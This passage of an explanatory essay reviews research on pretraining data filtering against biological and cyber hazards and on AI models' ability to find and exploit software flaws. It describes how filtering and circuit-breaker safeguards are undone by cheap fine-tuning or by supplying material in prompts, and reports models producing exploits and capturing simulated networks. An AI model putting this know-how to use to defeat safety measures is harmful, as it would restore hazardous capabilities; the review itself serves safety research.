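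In *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) tested whether someone could misuse a program meant to design medicines. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents that had not been in its training data, and many others appeared to be new. The known agents show that the program could produce real hazards that weren't in its data. The new molecules are weaker evidence, because the researchers made none of them and only predicted their toxicity.

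King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, went further and used models trained on genetic sequences to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs tested, 16 produced working viruses. One differed enough from every known relative to count as a new species by a common standard. These viruses don't infect people, and their genomes are among the smallest known, so the result doesn't show that a model could design a virus dangerous to humans. But it does refute the content claim for whole genomes.

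In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The proteins were meant to bind to chosen targets, which is how many medicines work. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). A laboratory that can test many candidates needs only a few successes, but a protein that binds its target may still be useless as a medicine.

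These results are relevant to two dangers. A model might help more people cause harms that experts already know how to cause, or it might make possible a harm worse than any known one. The content claim matters mainly for the second. A model that only repeated its training data could still help with the first by explaining known methods to someone who would otherwise not understand them.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, connects these dangers to two kinds of AI. Large language models learn mainly from ordinary text and can explain science or help with laboratory work. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and produce new proteins or other biological designs. Sandbrink expected language models mainly to widen access to biological weapons, because past attempts to make them had often failed for lack of knowledge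 or practical skill. He expected design tools mainly to help experts, and to raise what he calls the ceiling of harm. He thought this ceiling would rise less for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because chemicals don't spread from person to person.

He described some of these effects only as possibilities. In 2023, design tools could make only proteins with fairly simple functions, and it was uncertain whether written advice could replace practical experience in a laboratory. He also expected that language models might eventually make worse harm possible too, once they could do research with little human help. He thought the greatest danger would come from combining the two kinds of AI, which could give many more people access to more harmful designs.

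OpenAI's protein designs make this distinction less clear. Sandbrink classified the models largely by the data they learned from, and GPT-6 belongs with the language models on that basis, but it can now do some of the work of a design tool. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. A user with access to both kinds of model can combine them in the same way.

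## What does a model lose when dangerous material is left out of its training?

If a model's danger comes from hazardous material in its training data, removing that material should make the model safer. Researchers can test this by training two models the same way, one on all the data and one on a filtered version, and comparing what they can do. The results are the best experimental evidence that the danger comes from the data. Filtered models know much less than unfiltered ones about the removed subject, but about as much about most others. However, people can often put the missing material back with little effort, and filtering removes facts more thoroughly than skills.

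### How a filter works

Training sets can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers use a classifier, a smaller program that scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous. They discard every document that scores above a chosen threshold and train a model from scratch on the rest. Training from scratch is expensive, but methods for removing knowledge from a finished model mostly suppress it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

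Suppose that 1,000 of a million documents are hazardous, and that at some threshold the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless documents. It removes 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and misses 50 hazardous ones. A lower threshold would catch more of those 50 but discard more harmless text, much of it probably about neighbouring subjects such as ordinary medicine.

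Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards for an open-weight model, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Companies publish few details about such filters, so the public evidence about their effects comes mostly from models that researchers trained to study filtering, nearly all of which are far smaller than the leading models.

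### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. About 92% of the training documents never reached the classifier, which kept the computing power needed for filtering below 1% of that used for training.

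The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the key terms caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak version did the same in that stage but used the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, so it removed about 5% of the documents there instead of 9%.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew using the biology questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test. Experts wrote its questions to cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately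 and can't compare them.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models with the best safeguards added after training. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with other safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. It quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the same text did not change the filtered models'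 scores, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge to uncover.

The data-based account predicts these results. The models had the same design and the same amount of training, and differed only in their training data.

### A third of a small margin

Anthropic reported a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported that the model's score on hazardous questions fell by 33%. Its accuracy on WMDP actually fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or 2.9 percentage points. But blind guessing among four answers gives 25%, so the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8:

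(8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%.

Another way to read the figures is to suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4.

Accuracies of 33.7% and 30.8% then mean that the unfiltered model knew 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model knew 7.7%. The drop is larger than the stated error of 0.4 points on each score, so it is probably real. But the unfiltered model knew so little that the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a model that knows most of the answers. Filtering at this threshold caused no significant drop on tests of science, general knowledge, prose or code, while the results for mathematics varied more between thresholds.

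Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was the most accurate but too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried it as a second check after a smaller classifier. Surprisingly, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model. The researchers suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones. They found out which filter worked by training and testing models rather than by checking how well each classifier sorted documents.

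### Filtering words instead of documents

Both experiments removed whole documents, but a single document can mix hazardous and harmless material. A web page about growing vegetables in water may include one sentence about food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from training on English pages that occasionally contained a few words of French.

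In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data token by token. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to decide whether to flag it, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker also replaces them, so the model never sees them.

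The researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Filtering individual tokens harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical ability.

Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". They measured how badly a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text, then estimated how much computing power it would take to train an unfiltered model that does equally badly. It would take less than one 7,000th of what the filtered model's training had used. Document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30-fold.

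When developers balance a model's size against its data in the usual way, the computing power needed to train it grows roughly with the square of its number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computing power therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the exact figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the measurements.

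Other tests support the general finding. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On ordinary health questions that called for written answers, the token-filtered models scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Filtering also depends heavily on the quality of the labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate in larger models, but it somewhat reduces their general performance. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) left half the data unlabelled and had the filter treat that half as safe. Their filtered models were as good at the subjects the filter was meant to remove as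 an unfiltered model is after 85% of its training.

### Larger models lose more, but still improve

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland and colleagues found the same when they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from other text, while a larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement has to come from text about the subject.

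"More effective" here means that the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. Rathi and Radford's larger filtered models were still better at medicine than their smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with size than the unfiltered models did. For judging danger, a model's actual ability matters more than this gap, and a filter that keeps a small model below a dangerous level may not do the same for a much larger one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

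### Models of proteins

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

To test how well filtering works, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the researchers scored how closely the models' ranking matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

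| Improvement from the smallest model to the largest | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models gained only about a third as much on viral proteins and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Removing only some families of viruses mostly hurt performance on those families, so the models couldn't easily generalize from one family to another. This is encouraging for proposals to control access to hazardous biological data.

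The damage was uneven across virus families, however. Among the largest models, one family accounted for over three-quarters of the loss in ability to predict viral protein sequences, partly because the unfiltered models were best at that family. For some other families, filtering barely changed the models' predictions about mutations.

Some of the ability that the filter was meant to prevent also came back without any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, raised its average score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind.

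### Why behaviours are harder to remove

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found this puzzling at first. Two other teams had filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of these sets of models and found that filtering hadn't consistently made it more resistant to fine-tuning either.

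They suggest that the difference lies in how much exact knowledge a model needs. The result of a scientific experiment may appear in only a few documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn the result. A model needs no such knowledge to be abusive or go along with a harmful request. It can learn the word "pig" from farming manuals and how to address a stranger from published letters, and combine the two into an insult without having seen one in its training data.

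Rathi and Radford also argue that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions because they look unfamiliar. After the same refusal training, models trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way, because a model trained without it has still seen nearly all the same words in harmless sentences.

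### What the tests leave out

Most of these experiments measure danger with multiple-choice questions or by how well a model predicts text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that WMDP tests factual knowledge, while a real attempt to cause harm may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools over many steps. Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model could notice what a struggling beginner is doing wrong.

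One of the researchers' failed experiments shows how misleading such scores can be. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and mixed the results into the training data, hoping to make the models even less knowledgeable. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so they suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

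The problem is worse for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet connects a change in these models' scores to a change in biological risk. Their experiments show that filtering removes an ability, but they don't show how much safer this makes the model.

### Putting the material back

A user can give a filtered model the missing material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models did well when the summaries were in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with summaries in the prompt.

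The filtered models' success is consistent with the information theorem, because the prompt is a second source of facts. O'Brien and colleagues add that someone who can find the material with a search tool could also read it without a model, so the model might add little. Their test can't settle that, because any reader could have found the answers in the summary. They didn't check whether a filtered model could apply an unfamiliar paper to a practical problem that someone reading the paper couldn't solve.

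Fine-tuning is the other way to restore the material, and the studies of it seem to disagree. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of the training data with the most medical content, then trained models with up to a billion parameters on the rest. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, then trained the model further on the full data.

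| Filtered model | Further training, as a share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine | 0.0005% | matched the unfiltered model at predicting medical papers |
| O'Brien and colleagues, hazardous biology | 0.055% | largely resisted |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | up to 0.4% | matched the unfiltered model at predicting viral proteins |
| Marosi and Antal, Rust | 13% | 37% of its programs compiled, against 41% for the unfiltered model |

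The teams probably disagree largely because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up on medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, but answering a question about a particular experiment requires knowing the relevant fact. The attacks also differed in length. Marosi and Antal point out that the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* was 0.055% as long as the original training, while theirs was up to 13% as long.

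Reversing the filtering costs little by the standards of AI development. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of restoring their largest model at under $80 in computing time, and estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures apply only if someone already has suitable data. That is reasonable to assume for proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but it may not be for hazardous knowledge in text. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its documents and questions, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

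Developers can make this kind of recovery require more text. Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, roughly 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This is still very little text, but the advantage grew with model size.

### Missing facts and missing skills

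Filtering can remove a fact completely if the remaining documents contain no trace of it. For example, one WMDP question is about what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which a model can't work out from general biology. A skill is harder to remove because a model can learn much of it from other subjects.

Marosi and Antal showed this most clearly with chess. They trained models only on games in which no player ever gives check, then showed them the first check in other games. Among the legal replies, these models gave the highest probability to the move the human had played in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games. The filtered models had learned to choose a reply almost as well as the others without ever having seen a check in training.

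They were mainly missing the rule that a player in check has to respond to it. In a related experiment, a model could read replies to check but wasn't trained to predict them. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model trained normally. Adding the missing training shifted about a third of the model's probability away from such moves within the first million tokens, which is 0.9% of what an untrained model needs to learn to respond to check. The model had already learned how to rank the legal replies, so its ranking didn't change.

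To test whether advanced models simply learn anything quickly, Marosi and Antal taught the same models a made-up rule of equal difficulty, in which the correct moves were shuffled. The models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the real rule. This means they were already partway to learning the real rule, and not just fast learners. But the skill didn't always carry over. Training a model to answer checks by knights, which a player can't block, didn't help it in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

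This partial learning often doesn't show up in test scores. In one experiment, a model of chemical formulas had received no training in writing the symbol that closes a ring of atoms. It gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004, which would be a complete failure on any test. Two training steps later, the probability was 0.36. Marosi and Antal also compared pairs of models that all scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill, to see whether they could predict which model would learn it with less data. Predictions based on the models' scores were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Predictions based on how far the models' general training had progressed were right 85% of the time.

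As developers make a filtered model larger and more capable, it falls further behind an unfiltered model on the withheld skill, so the filter looks more effective. But the skill also becomes easier to add. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays an ability rather than preventing it. Their evidence is strong for skills such as chess and programming but weaker for viral proteins, where Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover the ability.

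Removing a skill more completely would mean removing related material as well. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on other positions in which a move would expose the king, the rest of the data contributed 63% less to the skill of answering checks. Such a filter soon removes things people want a model to know. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities for every user.

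Roland and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tried a more flexible method. They trained a model on all the data but directed much of what it learned from each hazardous subject into a separate module that developers could switch off. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering, and better than filtering when half the labels were missing. But Anthropic warns that both methods may fail to separate some abilities from general knowledge. Cybersecurity is a likely example, because finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it.

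## Where did the skill of finding unknown software flaws come from?

If repairing a program takes much the same understanding as attacking it, a model might learn to attack from ordinary code. On this capability-based account, developers should test for the skill even if they left security material, such as reports of old flaws and working attack code, out of the training data. The data-based account predicts that the skill mostly follows the amount of such material in the data. Two sets of results from 2026 bear on the disagreement. Anthropic described a model that found thousands of flaws nobody had reported, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared versions of one model trained with and without security material.

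### Why an unknown flaw is a good test

Many security tests ask a model to reproduce a flaw that someone has already reported. A model may pass because it worked out the flaw or because the report was in its training data. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing Anthropic's models on finding zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. If nobody has reported a flaw, the training data contains no report for the model to repeat.

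The answers are also easy to check. For the kind of flaw the researchers concentrated on, standard software can confirm that a program misbehaves. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 bugs in the web browser Firefox, and all of them were real.

An "unknown" flaw is simply one the software's maintainers don't know about. Someone else may have described it in a forgotten forum post that the model drew on, much as GPT-5 found papers Thomas Bloom had missed on the Erdős problems. That might explain an occasional discovery, but it is very unlikely to explain thousands.

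A more serious limit is that a new flaw can closely resemble old ones. A model that has read many reports of one kind of mistake may recognise the same mistake in a program where nobody has noticed it. Discovering a zero-day still refutes the content claim, because the finding was not in anyone's data. But it doesn't show whether the model learned how to look from security reports or from ordinary programming.

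### What Claude Mythos Preview did

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The company considered the model's security skills too dangerous for a general release, so it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, who could then repair important software first. Carlini and colleagues had tested the model without internet access, giving it a program with its source code and a short paragraph asking it to find a security flaw.

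It found flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, for 16 years. FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, but neither automatic tests nor human code reviewers had caught the flaw. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

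Anthropic counted thousands more flaws that the model rated as serious. Professional testers checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, the maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so the researchers could publicly describe only a few.

An attacker can do little with a flaw without an exploit, which is a working way to make the program do something it should prevent. The most quoted figure in Anthropic's account is about exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox, then tried several hundred times to exploit them and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. This large increase doesn't measure the discovery of unknown flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found these flaws and a later version of Firefox had fixed them.

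Another of Anthropic's tests combined the two skills. Models looked for ways to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched projects.

Carlini and colleagues write that "we did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, searching the new training material for hacking manuals would not have revealed the source of the danger.

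### What other testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that can be taken over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

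The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows what the model could do to a small, poorly protected company once it was inside the network. AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Anthropic's researchers later also addressed the worry about recall for exploits. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, all reported after the tested models' knowledge cutoff. In a simulation, Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

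It also seems to have gone beyond published methods. In another test, it exploited a known flaw in a way that Seunghyun Lee, who helped to create the test, had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complicated. Lee says that no public information about this approach existed, so a model couldn't have read about it.

### A jump in exploiting more than in finding

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and assessed the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen little difference between it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to comparisons that used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests on which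 both models scored close to the maximum. The difference was clear on harder tests.

AISI's results also differed between versions of the model. In its first report, AISI said that Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second simulation, of an industrial network. According to Epoch AI, AISI has also reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a data-transfer program that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it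 was better than the earlier tools. But those tools may have left little to find, in which case curl is weak evidence about programs that have been searched less carefully.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw. That fits the suspicion that models recognise known kinds of mistake in new code. It also suggests that the ability to find flaws grew over several generations of models, while the ability to exploit them rose abruptly, and that abrupt rise most needs explaining.

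### Did the model practise?

The skill could have come from reinforcement learning on security tasks. Hacking suits this kind of training very well, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Developers already have their models practise ordinary programming on sealed-off computers, and a company that regularly tests its models for hacking skill already has many suitable tasks.

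Mythos Preview's gains are also consistent with the skill coming from practice. They were very large in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other subjects. A bigger pretraining run usually brings modest gains in all subjects, whereas practice mainly improves the skills practised. All this evidence is circumstantial, though, because outsiders don't know which tasks Anthropic trained the model on, and the company's own statement is evidence against this explanation.

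A sudden jump doesn't have to come from special training either. An exploit is a chain of steps that all have to work. If a chain has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the chain in about 1% of its attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36%. A moderate improvement in general reliability can therefore look like a sudden new skill. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why we can't tell from the 181 exploits which of the two explanations is right.

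Both could also be partly true. "Not explicitly trained" might mean that Anthropic never set out to teach hacking, even if some security tasks were among the many programming tasks the model practised.

If the model learned this skill through practice, it would have written the attacks itself, and nobody could have found them in the pretraining data. In that case, the skill came from training data only if "data" includes the practice tasks.

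There is some case for including the tasks, since an inspector who found thousands that asked a model to break into programs would have good reason to worry. But she couldn't tell from the tasks alone how dangerous the model would become. A model learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt, so the same tasks could leave a weak model harmless and turn a strong one into an expert. To predict the outcome, she would need to know how often the model already succeeds, which is a measurement of its capabilities.

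### Moonshot's experiment

Anthropic didn't publish a comparison between Mythos Preview and a version trained without security material. Moonshot AI published something close to this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

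*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's finding that the model grew steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as the company added training. Moonshot traced this to some security material in the general text used in mid-training, a stage that follows the main part of pretraining, and to some reinforcement-learning tasks about security. Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. It still practised on security tasks, which shows how a company could truthfully deny that it meant to teach hacking even though its training did teach it.

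Moonshot removed the security material and security tasks from training but kept general programming, then compared the resulting model with one trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in popular software, with its defences switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. This test again measured the ability to exploit known flaws, so it provides little evidence about how the cuts affected the ability to find unknown ones.

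Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for both versions, for Kimi K3, and for a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* adds a score for GLM-5.3, another open-weight model. All five scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably had only 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
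|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the right kind of experiment, because they differed mainly in the material that Moonshot removed. But if the test had 21 tasks, the whole effect amounts to two of them. If the versions got different results on only those two tasks, and the cuts made no difference, the version without the cuts would still have won both by luck a quarter of the time. The cuts quite likely reduced the model's hacking skill somewhat, since filtering has reduced the skill it targeted in most other experiments, but this test can't show by how much.

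The scores may understate the effect because they are so high. With three attempts per task, a model that succeeds in half of its attempts solves 87.5% of the tasks, if all are equally hard. A model that succeeds in 90% of its attempts solves 99.9%, so a 40-point difference in reliability becomes a 12-point difference in score. The version without the cuts had only two tasks left to solve, so more skill couldn't have raised its score by much. Epoch AI pointed out, in discussing Mythos Preview, that harder tests exist. IT之家's table includes results on two of them for the released version but none for the version without the cuts.

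Even a larger and harder test would leave doubt about what general programming skill achieves alone. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some of the new security material. The 17 tasks that the released model solved therefore show what it could do after Moonshot filtered the new material, probably with some security knowledge from K3.

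### What the predecessor adds

The gap between K3 and the released K3.1 Pro is much larger, at ten tasks, and is unlikely to be luck. But the two models differ in too many ways to say what caused it. K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning in hundreds of subjects, and IT之家 reports that Moonshot also changed part of the network's design. The gain could come from better programming skills, more practice at long tasks of any kind, or security material that the filter missed.

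The comparison is still hard to explain with the data-based account. Moonshot tried to remove all the new security material, so an inspector who judged danger by such material would have expected K3.1 Pro to be about as dangerous as K3, but it solved more than twice as many tasks. If the filter worked reasonably well, most of that gain came from training that didn't look hazardous.

K3 could still be dangerous despite its low score. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested it on the same simulated company network that Mythos Preview had captured. According to their assessment, published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, but it captured the whole network in one of its ten attempts.

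Moonshot used both approaches. It removed data, but its goal was to limit the model's capability. According to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company wanted to avoid releasing a model that would advance the limit of what any AI can do in attacks. Moonshot couldn't determine whether it had met that goal from what it had deleted, so it had to test the model.

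### How far programming skill carries over

If attack skill were the same as programming skill, models would rank in the same order on tests of both. We can roughly check this with IT之家's table, in which Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests general programming, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the ability to exploit known flaws.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
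| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

GLM-5.3 is the weakest of the five models at both programming and attacks, so the two skills are related. But K3.1 Pro is nearly level with Opus 5.5 at programming and well behind it at attacks. GPT-6 Astra scores lower than both at programming, yet it is the best of the five at attacks.

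K3 was already far behind the leading US models in July, before Moonshot announced any cuts, so the cuts alone may not explain K3.1 Pro's weakness at attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the earlier gap. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. A model trained that way would learn most about whatever those outputs covered, so it could learn a good deal about programming but little about attacks. If the accusation is correct, K3's weakness supports the data-based account, because the contents of its training data would have held back one skill while others improved.

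DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's results are another reason not to treat programming skill as a single quantity. It scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost the same as GLM-5.3, but solved 18 tasks on Moonshot's security test to GLM-5.3's 12, assuming the test had 21 tasks. On DeepSWE, another programming test in the same table, it beat GLM-5.3 by ten points and scored slightly higher than every other model listed. Its attack skill therefore looks surprising if programming skill is measured by Terminal-Bench, but not if it is measured by DeepSWE.

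The results suggest that general programming skill gives a model much of the ability to attack software, and that security material and practice add to it by an amount nobody has measured well. A better experiment would exclude security material from every stage of a large model's training, then have the model search for unknown flaws. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity material from pretraining, but their largest model was less than 1/500 the size of Kimi K3.

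Anyone who tried this with a large model would first have to decide what counts as security material. Manuals and attack code are easy to recognise. But programmers constantly repair flaws in public, and the history of an ordinary open-source project shows the code before and after each repair. A model can learn from that history both how to write safe programs and what unsafe ones look like.

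## If the information is already public, what danger does a model add?

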